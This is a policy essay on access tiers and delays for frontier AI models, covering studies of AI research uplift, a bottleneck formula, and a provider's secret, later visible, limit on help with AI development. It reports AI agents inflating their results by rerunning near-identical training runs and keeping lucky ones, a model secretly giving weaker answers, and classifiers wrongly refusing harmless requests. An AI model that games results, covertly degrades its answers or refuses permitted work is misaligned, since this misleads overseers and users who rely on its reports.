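But the agents' research judgement was poor. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within the first ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the design of a study, the agents added caveats and continued. A second attempt at one of the projects, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

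In a narrower test with a numerical score, Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for the later stage of training, after a model has learned from its main body of data (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous count, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for that reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

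Both models also made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from the lucky ones. Someone would have to check all the work before using it, which would take up some of the time the AI saves.

These experiments measured what AI can do with nobody directing it, so a score of 15% does not mean that Sol speeds up research by 15%. In a laboratory, researchers would choose the questions and notice the dead ends. The experiments suggest that the uplift at Anthropic comes mostly from faster engineering, and METR likewise found that AI had not yet carried out major model-training tasks there independently. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. Kirgis and colleagues also do not know how much of frontier development needs open-ended research rather than steady work on a measurable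 target, which agents already do well. Stronger models have come out since both experiments.

### Measuring the speed-up of individual developers

METR's trial of experienced open-source programmers in early 2025 is still the best-known experiment on the subject, though it is now mostly of historical interest. METR randomly assigned each of the programmers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer), but the programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

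METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the new recruits finished them 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero.

By then the method was becoming less reliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, and METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had left out tasks they did not want to do without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial therefore missed many cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than it measured.

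Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI, which the programmers in the first trial got badly wrong. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. A larger survey by METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value, because people who finish tasks much faster may spend the saved time on things that hardly matter. Kwa puts the average self-reported uplift among METR's survey participants, a wide range of engineers and researchers, at around 2.

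### A laboratory with less compute

Anthropic could buy more chips as its researchers sped up, but a foreign laboratory under export controls may not be able to. If AI quadruples researchers' output at both, Greenblatt's formula gives a fourfold research speedup for a laboratory that also quadruples its computing power, and a speedup of about 2.1 times (4^0.55) for one with a fixed stock of chips.

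Even that may be too optimistic for the second laboratory, because in the formula better researchers bring the same proportional benefit however few chips a laboratory has. If its chips are already in constant use, new ideas mostly add to the experiments waiting to run.

Running the model also takes computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who says that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times more compute than outsiders do, and have stronger models that they have not released. The figure is rough and comes from a social media post, but a company running thousands of copies of an unreleased model can still do things that an ordinary customer cannot. So even a recipient with "full access" to everything on sale would have less help than Anthropic's own staff.

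However, a laboratory that is behind can copy methods that others have already found, so engineering probably makes up more of its work than it does at the frontier. This could increase its uplift, since engineering is what AI does best. Epoch's experiment suggests that this effect is limited, because models that had already learned about the human training method, or were given its paper, still could not match its score. A laboratory short of chips still seems more likely than not to get less uplift than Anthropic, but none of these studies measured this.

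### Slowdown gained and value kept

To judge an access tier, a provider needs to know how many months the tier slows AI research compared with full access, and what share of full access's economic benefit it preserves.

For both measures, the baseline has to be the AI that the recipient could use anyway. A foreign laboratory refused an American model uses an open-weight model, another company's service or a model of its own. A calculation that compares full access with no AI will therefore exaggerate the effect of refusal.

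The same applies to economic value. Suppose full access would add $100 million a year to the output of a country's hospitals and exporters, a restricted tier would add $90 million, and the best substitute would add $70 million. Since the country could get $70 million without the provider's help, full access would add $30 million beyond the substitute, and the restricted tier would add $20 million. The tier therefore delivers two-thirds of the gain from full access, not the 90% suggested by comparing the totals.

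### The bottleneck formula

Let *a* be the share of research time that AI can speed up, and *u* the factor by which it does so. In a project that would take one year without AI, the work that AI cannot help with still takes 1−*a* of a year, and the rest shrinks from *a* to *a*/*u*. The speed of research compared with unaided work is therefore

research speed = 1/((1−*a*) + *a*/*u*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. AI cannot shorten the time spent waiting for experiments, so a laboratory with few chips will usually have a lower *a*, the share of work that AI can speed up. However good the model becomes, it can make research at most 1/(1−*a*) times as fast, which is twice as fast if AI cannot speed up half of the work.

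In an example with invented numbers, AI can speed up half of a laboratory's research time (*a* = 0.5), and a project would take 12 months without AI.

| What the laboratory uses | *u* | Research speed | Time needed | Delay compared with full access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | 4 | 1.6 | 7.5 months | none |
| Restricted tier | 2 | 1.33 | 9 months | 1.5 months |
| Best substitute, after a refusal | 1.5 | 1.2 | 10 months | 2.5 months |

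The tier halves the speed-up on the work that AI can help with, and delays the laboratory by six weeks. Refusing to sell it anything adds only one more month, for a total delay of 2.5 months. Someone who forgot about the substitute would compare 7.5 months with full access to 12 months without AI, and would estimate the delay from refusal at 4.5 months, nearly twice the true figure.

A better substitute shrinks these gains. If the laboratory could get an open-weight model with *u* = 3, it would finish in eight months under either the tier or the refusal, because it would use that model for research and keep the restricted one for other things. The gain from either policy would then be half a month. If the substitute were as good as full access, there would be no gain.

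If the laboratory continues at the same speeds on further projects, each year on the restricted tier it does what it would have done in ten months with full access, so it falls another two months behind each year. With only the substitute, it falls another three months behind each year.

The result depends heavily on *a*. With the same three values of *u*:

| Share of research time AI can speed up (*a*) | Months with full access | Months with the tier | Months with the substitute | Delay from the tier | Delay from refusal |
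|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 9.75 | 10.5 | 11 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 9 | 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 5.25 | 7.5 | 9 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 3.9 | 6.6 | 8.4 | 2.7 | 4.5 |

The delay grows in direct proportion to *a*, the share of the work AI can help with, while the project itself gets shorter. The restricted tier makes the project 8% longer than it would be with full access when AI can help with a quarter of the work, and 69% longer when it can help with nine-tenths. A tier that hardly matters today could therefore matter a lot once AI can do most of a researcher's job. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration at Anthropic from continuing over the next year, which suggests that *a* is rising there.

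The formula probably understates uplift, and so the slowdown too, because it assumes that every project needs a fixed mix of the two kinds of work. In practice, when code takes less effort to write, researchers can run more experiments and spend less time choosing between them. Kwa points out that a strict bottleneck could not have produced Anthropic's figures. If coding had taken half of everyone's time and the rest of the work had set a hard limit, code output could at most have doubled, but it rose eightfold. With the same values of *a* and *u*, the more flexible Cobb-Douglas formula gives times of 6, 8.5 and 9.8 months, a gain of 2.5 months for the tier and 3.8 for refusal.

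### Finding the numbers for a real tier

None of the studies above compares full access, a restricted tier and a substitute, so the values of *u* in the example are guesses. A provider could run that comparison by giving similar teams the same research tasks but different models. METR is considering two designs that would suit this comparison, one with fixed tasks and one that assigns AI by developer instead of by task. Recruiting would be easier than in METR's trials, because nobody would have to work without AI.

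The teams would need a realistic allowance of chips, because a trial with Anthropic's computing power would do little to predict the tier's effect on a laboratory that has a tenth as much. Experts would also have to grade the results, as they did for Kirgis and colleagues, because counting finished experiments or lines of code would reward a model for producing a lot of unneeded work. Measuring value kept would require a parallel trial with ordinary tasks, such as hospital scheduling or accounting software. The provider would have to repeat both trials whenever a better substitute came out.

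## What does a delay of some months withhold?

At the pace of progress in late 2026, a three-month-old model can handle software tasks a little over half as long as the newest model can, and a year-old model can handle tasks about a tenth as long. That loss would hold back an AI laboratory, though a three-month delay can't put it more than three months behind where it would be with full access. Most businesses would lose little, because they have hardly begun to use AI. Software companies and cyber defenders would lose much more.

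### Three rules for setting the date

The simplest rule ends the delay a fixed number of months after some event. Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) proposed such a rule for a different purpose in *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*. A laboratory that deploys a frontier model would have to publish a smaller version, with 0.5% to 5% as many parameters, one to three months later. The wait gives the laboratory time to check that outsiders can't use the small model to extract the large one's abilities or break its safeguards. A fixed delay makes planning easy for a foreign hospital or software company because it knows the date in advance.

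Justen suggests offering models one to three generations behind, which makes the length of the delay depend on the provider's release schedule. A recipient one generation behind gets each model when the provider releases its successor, so the delay is two months if new generations come out every two months and a year if they come out once a year. If progress stopped altogether, a recipient would catch up under a delay fixed in months but would stay behind for good under one set in generations.

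Generations also differ in how much they improve on the previous one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic's scores jumped with its first Mythos model and then climbed about 1.6 times as fast as before. If so, being one generation behind would have been a much bigger handicap just after that jump than just before it. The provider also decides what counts as a generation, so it could lengthen or shorten the delay by changing version numbers.

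A provider could instead release a model abroad once anyone can download something equally good. The AI Diffusion Rule's rising threshold for the weights of closed models followed the same logic. But access after such a delay is of little use in bargaining, because the recipient gets almost nothing that it could not already have for free. For the offer to have value, the delay has to end while the model is still better than the open-weight alternatives.

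### Who starts the clock?

Laboratories use their models before they sell them. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this internal deployment, meaning that a system is available only to the organisation that developed it. A delay "after first use" and a delay "after release" can therefore differ by months. Anthropic's Mythos-class models show how much the choice of starting point matters:

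| The clock starts when | Date in 2026 | A three-month delay ends |
|---|---|---|
| Most Anthropic employees can use an early version | Late February | Late May |
| Outside partners get Mythos Preview | April | July |
| The public can use a model of this class | 9 June | 9 September |

Under the last of these rules, a recipient on a nominal three-month delay would have received a model of this class more than six months after Anthropic's staff did.

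Mythos was an unusually cautious release, but a delay of some weeks or months before release is normal. *Under the Radar*, a policy paper from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, estimates that unreleased models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. The paper explains that engineers need weeks to train a new model to refuse harmful requests, build infrastructure that makes it cheaper to run, and improve it on important tasks. OpenAI took longer to release its reasoning model o3, which it announced in December 2024 and released four months later.

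A different calculation also gives about two months. *If it's not safe for the public* (Brinton) compares Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026, using the company's benchmark index as published by METR. The internal models led by about 5 points on average. Scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so 5 points is about two months of progress. dprkay gets only three weeks for two of the internal models, but these became available on the same dates as public models, when the gap should be small. Brinton's average also includes the long periods when employees had a new model and customers were still waiting.

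The gap may be widening. The America First Policy Institute expects it to grow as companies release models to selected partners before the public. Stix and colleagues argue that a laboratory whose models speed up its own research has a reason to sell less of its best work, and that some systems may only ever be used internally. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that staff at both companies worry that some internal models are too powerful ever to release. If the delay for foreign recipients starts at public release, it would never start for such a model, and the provider would have imposed a complete ban without announcing it.

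Commercial pressure discourages a company from keeping its best models to itself, since it would have trouble growing its revenue if it stopped selling better ones. But it could keep its best model and sell smaller models trained on that model's outputs. A recipient might then get every product on the agreed date and still have access to models that fall further behind those the provider's staff use.

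Counting the delay from the start of internal use would close this loophole, but someone would have to know when that use began. Foreign governments can't see this, and the American government often can't either. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose any system that matches or beats their own best model on the government's tests, whatever its stage of development. One version of the proposal would require regular reports, for example every month. The institute proposes this for American security, but an agreement with a foreign recipient would need the same information.

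A restriction that names particular models becomes outdated even more easily. The June order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The think tank cites reports that a successor finished training later that month and was not subject to the controls, so Anthropic's foreign employees could in principle have used a better model than the ones the order barred them from.

Some proposals would limit the provider's own head start. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a waiting period during which a laboratory may not use a newly trained model to help build a more capable one. The period might last 60 to 90 days at first, and much longer later. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would also require public access to the model for at least 90 days before it is used to help build its successor. Brinton would go further and restrict laboratories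 to publicly released models for their own research.

These proposals are about the pace and safety of AI development, but they would also change the effect of a foreign delay. Under Patel's rule, if foreign access began 90 days after public release, a foreign laboratory could start using a model for its research on the same day that the provider's own staff could start using it to build a successor. The delay would still slow the recipient compared with immediate access, but it would no longer give the provider a lead in this use of the model. That may be good enough if the purpose is to slow everyone, but to stay ahead, the provider would have to make foreign laboratories wait longer than its own researchers.

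### The same delay withholds more when progress is faster

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's latest update on time horizons, find that they are doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. From 2019 to early 2025 they doubled about every seven months. If *d* is the delay and *T* the doubling time, both in months, the delayed model's time horizon is shorter by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*):

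| Delay | Doubling every 7 months (2019 to early 2025) | Doubling every 3.6 months (late 2026) | Doubling every 1.8 months (if the pace doubled again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times shorter | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

The longest time horizon of any public model in November 2026 was about 27 hours, or more than three working days. On the current trend, a recipient with a three-month delay would have a model with a horizon of about 15 hours. A six-month delay would reduce that to about 8.5 hours, and a year's delay to less than three hours.

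A three-month delay now withholds about as much as a six-month delay did on the older trend. So an agreement that fixes the delay in months withholds more as progress speeds up. A recipient would be wise to ask for a delay that shrinks as models improve faster, for example through a promise that its model will always have at least half the time horizon of the best public one.

The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated it while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, which would put the factor for a six-month delay between 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons are much less certain, since a consistent error in the human times could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. But a delay's effect depends on the ratio between two horizons,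 so an error that scales both equally cancels out. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks.

However, equal ratios don't always mean equal steps in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a curve to results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of half an hour were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Above half an hour, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The horizons compared here are all in that range, so the ratios in the table should be a meaningful measure of differences in ability.

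It is more doubtful whether they mean much for everyday work. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, and AI developers can train models on such tasks by trial and error. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two other tests in the update that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A delay withholds less in work where the newest model isn't much better than the last one.

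*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) examines the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, using data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. Estimates extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as the figure from real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one from Google. OpenAI's figure, about 12 minutes by Naam's ratios, also grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend would predict.

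Naam's comparison has weaknesses. Some tasks in real work may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse, and Anthropic may be further ahead, though it has published less about its internal use. But if a slow trend in real work is typical, a six-month delay withholds much less of a model's useful ability than the two-thirds one would infer from the table.

### What might a delay do to AI research?

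Longer tasks don't translate directly into faster research. In mid-2026 a researcher who feared that safety researchers outside the laboratories would lose access to the best models tried to estimate the effect of a delay on research itself. The estimates use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario. They show how many times faster AI would make software research, for people using the newest internal model and for people with a three- or six-month delay:

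| Date | Milestone | Newest model | Three-month delay | Six-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Automated Coder | 2.8x | about 2x | about 1.5x |
| February 2029 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 84x | 9x | 3.3x |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700x | 84x | 9x |

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the Automated Coder milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks.

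The figures for a delay are the uplift that the newest model gave three or six months earlier, which is why 84x appears twice. A three-month delay would reduce a team's research speed by about 30% in June 2028 and by 95% in May 2029.

These numbers are forecasts, and they are already out of date. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the project's forecasts to only slightly earlier dates. Less than three months later, METR published its estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) takes that estimate to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

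They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, and put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. What the table's second row describes could therefore happen more than a year early. But the forecasting model was so wrong about the next three months that it is weak evidence for a figure like 1,700x. The numbers are less believable than the pattern, which is that a delay matters more as AI contributes more to research, provided that new models keep adding to that contribution.

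The person who made the table thought it would overstate the effect on safety researchers, because much of their work benefits less from AI than software research does. A foreign AI laboratory mostly does the kind of work the table describes, but a shortage of chips would limit its gains from even the newest model, as the bottleneck formula shows.

Figures for 2026 are smaller but less speculative. In one version of their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. If newer models caused the whole increase, a laboratory like Anthropic that received models six months late would have worked at 1.2 times its unaided speed in November instead of 1.7, losing more than two-thirds of the speed-up. Some of the increase probably came from researchers learning to use the tools, which a delay doesn't prevent, so the real loss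 would be smaller.

### The most a delay can gain

A recipient on a three-month delay does everything with the models it would have had three months earlier. It follows the same path as it would with full access, three months late, and keeps whatever work it managed to do in the first three months. Its slowdown is therefore always less than three months. In general, for a delay of *D* months:

work done by month *t* = work done by month *t* − *D* with full access + work done in the first *D* months

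How close the slowdown comes to this limit depends on how fast the models are improving. The following example, with invented numbers, measures a year's work in months of research without AI:

| Uplift from the newest model over the year | Work done with full access | Work done with a three-month delay | Slowdown gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 1.5 to 2 | 21 months | 19.5 months | About 3 weeks |
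| Rises from 2 to 16, doubling every four months | 81 months | 48 months | About 2.5 months |

In the first case, a three-month delay barely slows the laboratory, because the model from three months earlier was nearly as useful. In the second, the laboratory does 40% less work in the year but is still only two and a half months behind.

The main difference between a fixed delay and a restriction that permanently slows a recipient's research is that the setback from a delay doesn't grow each year. In the previous section's example, the restricted tier put the laboratory another two months behind every year. With a three-month delay, the recipient builds each of its own models at most three months late, even after those models begin to speed up its research. If the provider wants the recipient to reach some level of AI a year later, it needs a delay of at least a year. At the current pace,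 the model it offered after a year's delay would have a tenth of the time horizon of the newest model.

A delay of a few months may still be valuable. If the table above is even roughly right, three months could eventually separate a laboratory with 84-fold uplift from one with 1,700-fold uplift. Three months could also be enough to test a dangerous model or negotiate over its use. In 2026, with research speeding up by a factor of two or less, a three-month delay gains much less.

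### What slow adopters lose

The argument that a delay of some months withholds little depends on most of the economy being slow to adopt AI. About a quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. In a Gallup survey from the third quarter of that year, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it daily. Recipients poorer than the United States may well adopt it even more slowly.

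In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%, even though models had improved greatly. If better models quickly produced better results for ordinary companies, that share should have grown. The figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so companies that already benefited may have started to benefit more. But for most of the rest, the obstacle seems to be something like old software, missing data or staff who have not learned to use the tools, rather than the age of the model.

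In that case a delay would withhold little. Suppose a country's annual benefit from AI is growing by 40% a year, with half of that growth coming from better models and half from people learning to use them. Giving the country models that are six months older then reduces its benefit by about 8%. The 40% is invented, but an 8% loss is small compared with the two-thirds of its research speed-up that a laboratory might have lost from a six-month delay in 2026. As long as AI's usefulness grows faster in research than in the rest of the economy, a laboratory loses more from a delay than a hospital does.

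That calculation covers the total benefit of using AI. The value kept could be much lower, because the hospitals may be able to get an equally good old model elsewhere.

A delay can set back a slow adopter as much as a fast one. Suppose a hospital needs a year to test a diagnostic assistant, connect it to patient records and train its doctors. If it can't begin until the model arrives, a three-month delay postpones the whole project by three months. The hospital can avoid this by starting with an older model and replacing it later, but only if the older model is good enough. If the new model is the first that can do the job safely, the hospital and its patients lose three months of benefit. A provider could reduce that loss by letting foreign hospitals and regulators test the model under supervision during the delay.

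### Software, security and science

More than 60% of US firms in computing and publishing use AI, according to the same Census figures, and these firms are the most likely to notice a new model. Many would switch quickly without deciding to, because some coding tools move customers to the newest model automatically. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the company's use of its model Astra before release. Sottiaux called this early use probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage at the time and said the team had brought some plans forward by six months.

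Sottiaux had a product to promote, and OpenAI has more computing power and more experience with coding agents than almost any customer. Still, the company spends heavily on this kind of help. Liberty reports that the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI output a day at customer prices, or about $150,000 over a working year. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 days of AI agent work for every day of human work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that the company's researchers were writing code faster and running more experiments, but that overall progress would probably not increase as much as these measures.

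Naam's figures from the same company suggest smaller gains from each new model. The two accounts are compatible if most of the benefit comes from using many agents on short tasks. An older model could do much of that work, so a foreign software company with delayed access would lose less than Sottiaux's six months. But it would lose more than the average business, because it competes with American firms that have the newest model, and customers it loses to a competitor that ships first may not come back when the delay ends.

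A delay does its most obvious harm to security. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start over attackers. Delaying access for a whole country leaves its banks, hospitals and power companies behind any attackers who get the same abilities sooner, whether from another provider, a stolen model or a broken safeguard. The America First Policy Institute calls cyber abilities at the level of Mythos 5 "must-haves" for US national security agencies, and foreign agencies presumably need them too. A country still gets most of the economic benefits if a model arrives three months late, but the model can't undo a break-in that happened in the meantime.

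In science the loss depends on the field. A model that can solve a mathematics problem or design a useful protein when its predecessor could not may be worth far more, and the group that gets it first may win the patent or the credit. A country with delayed access loses less than its research groups do, since its scientists can read the published result. In work that needs months of laboratory experiments or clinical trials, a somewhat better model at the start may save little time. METR's tests of judgement suggest that models are improving more slowly at choosing what to study than at solving problems with a checkable answer.

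A provider could exempt some of these users from the delay. Cyber defenders would be the easiest to exempt, because there are relatively few of them and governments already know who runs the power grid. Software companies would be much harder, because every AI laboratory is also a software company and could get early access through a subsidiary that makes ordinary applications.

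## Can help with AI development be withheld while ordinary coding is allowed?

A provider can withhold some help with AI development by refusing the few tasks that hardly anyone except the builder of a large AI model has to do, and most customers will never notice. But AI laboratories also get a great deal of help with programming, data handling and debugging, which banks and hospitals need too. A restriction narrow enough to spare them can't slow a laboratory very much.

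The main real-world example is Claude Fable 5. Anthropic at first hid the model's limit on helping with AI development from users, but made it visible within two days.

### The hidden limit

Anthropic said it wanted to avoid speeding up less careful developers. Its terms of service already forbade customers to build competing models with Claude, but a contract mostly restrains companies that intend to honor it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 says that enforcing the rule with software "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms". According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, Anthropic seemed to have rivals in mind, especially in China, though the limit did not distinguish between countries.

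*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay published the day after the launch, reproduces the original policy in full. Under this policy, Fable 5 would still answer requests for help with frontier AI development, but less well. Anthropic named three ways to weaken the answers. Software could alter the user's prompt before it reached the model, apply a steering vector (a set of numbers that pushes the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use parameter-efficient fine-tuning (which changes a model's behaviour by training a small number of weights). In each case, the answer would look normal to the user.

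Anthropic expected the affected 0.03% of traffic to be concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These figures don't show how much of an AI laboratory's traffic the limit affected. If the affected organisations used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their traffic (0.03 divided by 0.1). If they used it ten times as much, which seems more likely for companies that train AI models, the share could have been as low as 3%.

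### The reversal

Anthropic's launch post did not mention the limit on AI development, though it listed the other classifiers and promised to tell users whenever one of them switched their request to another model. The limit appeared on page 13 of the 319-page system card, where readers found it within hours.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports some reactions to the policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought it supported the theory that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, worried about how it would affect people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, so the frontier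 would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated.

Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, suspected a commercial motive as well. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, he accepted the visible limits on cyber security and biology as consistent, but asked why Anthropic had not used the same kind of classifier for AI research. His suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic called the limits on AI research "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of its system card, and judged in the same document that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers. But Anthropic could want to protect its lead and also believe that its rivals are less careful.

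Late on 10 June Anthropic gave way and announced the visible fallback to Claude Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation for first choosing an invisible safeguard. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it takes time to make one robust enough. It could aim an invisible safeguard more narrowly, and so release Fable 5 sooner with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Willison welcomed the notice but would have preferred no limit on help with AI development.

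Howard's objection applies to the visible version just as much, since Anthropic's researchers can still use the full model.

### What the gate covers now

Anthropic's later help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, which also covers Fable 5.1, gives slightly different examples: distributed training infrastructure, the design of machine-learning chips, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". It omits pretraining pipelines, which were among the June examples. Since these are only examples, Anthropic may still restrict that work.

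A kernel is a small program that makes a chip do one type of calculation as fast as possible. Laboratories with Nvidia's chips can start from many published kernels, while those with unusual chips have to write more of their own. Anthropic doesn't say which chips it means. If they include the ones Chinese companies make as substitutes for Nvidia's, this part of the restriction affects laboratories under export controls the most, even though the rule is the same for everyone.

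The classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a user can trigger one without typing anything about AI development. In Anthropic's apps, the weaker Opus model that takes over stays in place for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, even if the classifier was wrong.

The gate now extends beyond the Fable models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates that model's ability in AI research at or slightly above that of Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards. Fable 5.1 was then three weeks old. If Opus 5.5 had gone on sale without a gate, any customer could have used it to get the help that Fable 5.1 withheld, so Anthropic had to restrict both. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation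 with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 passes flagged AI-development requests to Opus 5, which has no such gate.

The newest version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) names only cyber security and biology safeguards in its introduction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, describes looser safeguards, mainly in those two fields, as the only difference between Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2. Neither source shows that Anthropic has dropped the gate, because the June launch post also left it out and a gate that applied to both versions would not be a difference between them.

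Cyber defenders and biomedical researchers can apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's help pages describe no similar programme for AI researchers. This is expected of a rule meant to hold back competitors, but it also leaves out university groups that study AI safety.

### Should the user know?

If users are notified when a safeguard limits an answer, an attacker can tell whether an attempt to get round it has worked. This is harder to tell if the model gives a slightly worse answer without notice, because that could be its best effort. This is the one serious argument for secrecy in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, which otherwise opposes it. The essay also asks why, if hidden limits are harder to beat, Anthropic did not hide its limits on cyberattacks, where the danger is greater. One possible answer is that hiding them could harm honest users, since a defender who asks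 for a program's flaws and gets a deliberately incomplete list may conclude that the program is safe.

Readers of the essay disagreed about whether secrecy would work. One expected a Chinese laboratory to learn to recognise the weakened answers within hours, leaving only ordinary developers fooled. Another doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the full model do AI research would have nothing to compare them with. Anthropic withdrew the hidden limit before either prediction could be tested.

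The company has since made probing more expensive. It charges for requests blocked over biology, distillation or AI development, even if the model hasn't produced any output, to "disrupt coordinated attacks" on the safeguards. Requests that the cyber classifiers block before the model produces any output are free. A well-funded laboratory could afford these charges, so they are at most a partial replacement for secrecy.

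Secrecy also hides the provider's mistakes. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* credits much of the past improvement in Anthropic's classifiers to users who complained about unnecessary refusals, but users can't complain about a block they don't know about. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit without outsiders knowing, since customers would notice only that the model had got worse.

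Anthropic replied that the hidden limit made few mistakes because it was narrow. That may be true, but customers could not check it. They soon found errors in the safeguards they could see. On Fable 5's second day, a journalist at Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got the older model because the question had set off the biology classifier. A reader of the essay reported a switch to Opus 4.8 while Fable 5 was looking for mistakes in the mathematics of a published machine-learning paper.

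These early errors seem to have been temporary. Anthropic reported that by September its false positive rates were lowest in biology, distillation and AI development, though it gave no figures. If so, the hidden limit mainly allowed an earlier launch, because after three months Anthropic had a visible gate that it considered fairly precise. A provider that planned a foreign tier in advance would have those three months to build such a gate before launch.

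The limit damaged trust among many more people than it directly affected. Ready, the travel-app developer, complained of being unable to tell whether a bad answer came from a confused model, an unsolvable problem or a hidden policy. Interconnects called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice misaligned. Anthropic could fairly say that it had disclosed the policy and that 99.97% of traffic would be unaffected. But it did not tell users when the limit was applied, so anybody whose work came near the restricted area had reason to wonder whether their answers had been affected. Keeping the policy secret would have prevented these doubts only until somebody found out about it.

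Safety researchers, who rely heavily on coding agents, were among those who wondered whether the limit would affect them. Some study how to make a model safer during its training and others examine what happens inside it, and both kinds of work resemble frontier development. When the essay's author asked friends in the field, hardly any could tell whether they would be affected, and they were very hesitant to use Fable 5 at all. A secret limit would also make outside tests of the model inaccurate. An evaluator who unknowingly tested a weakened version would underestimate the model's ability to do AI research, which would mislead anyone trying to judge how fast AI could speed up its own development.

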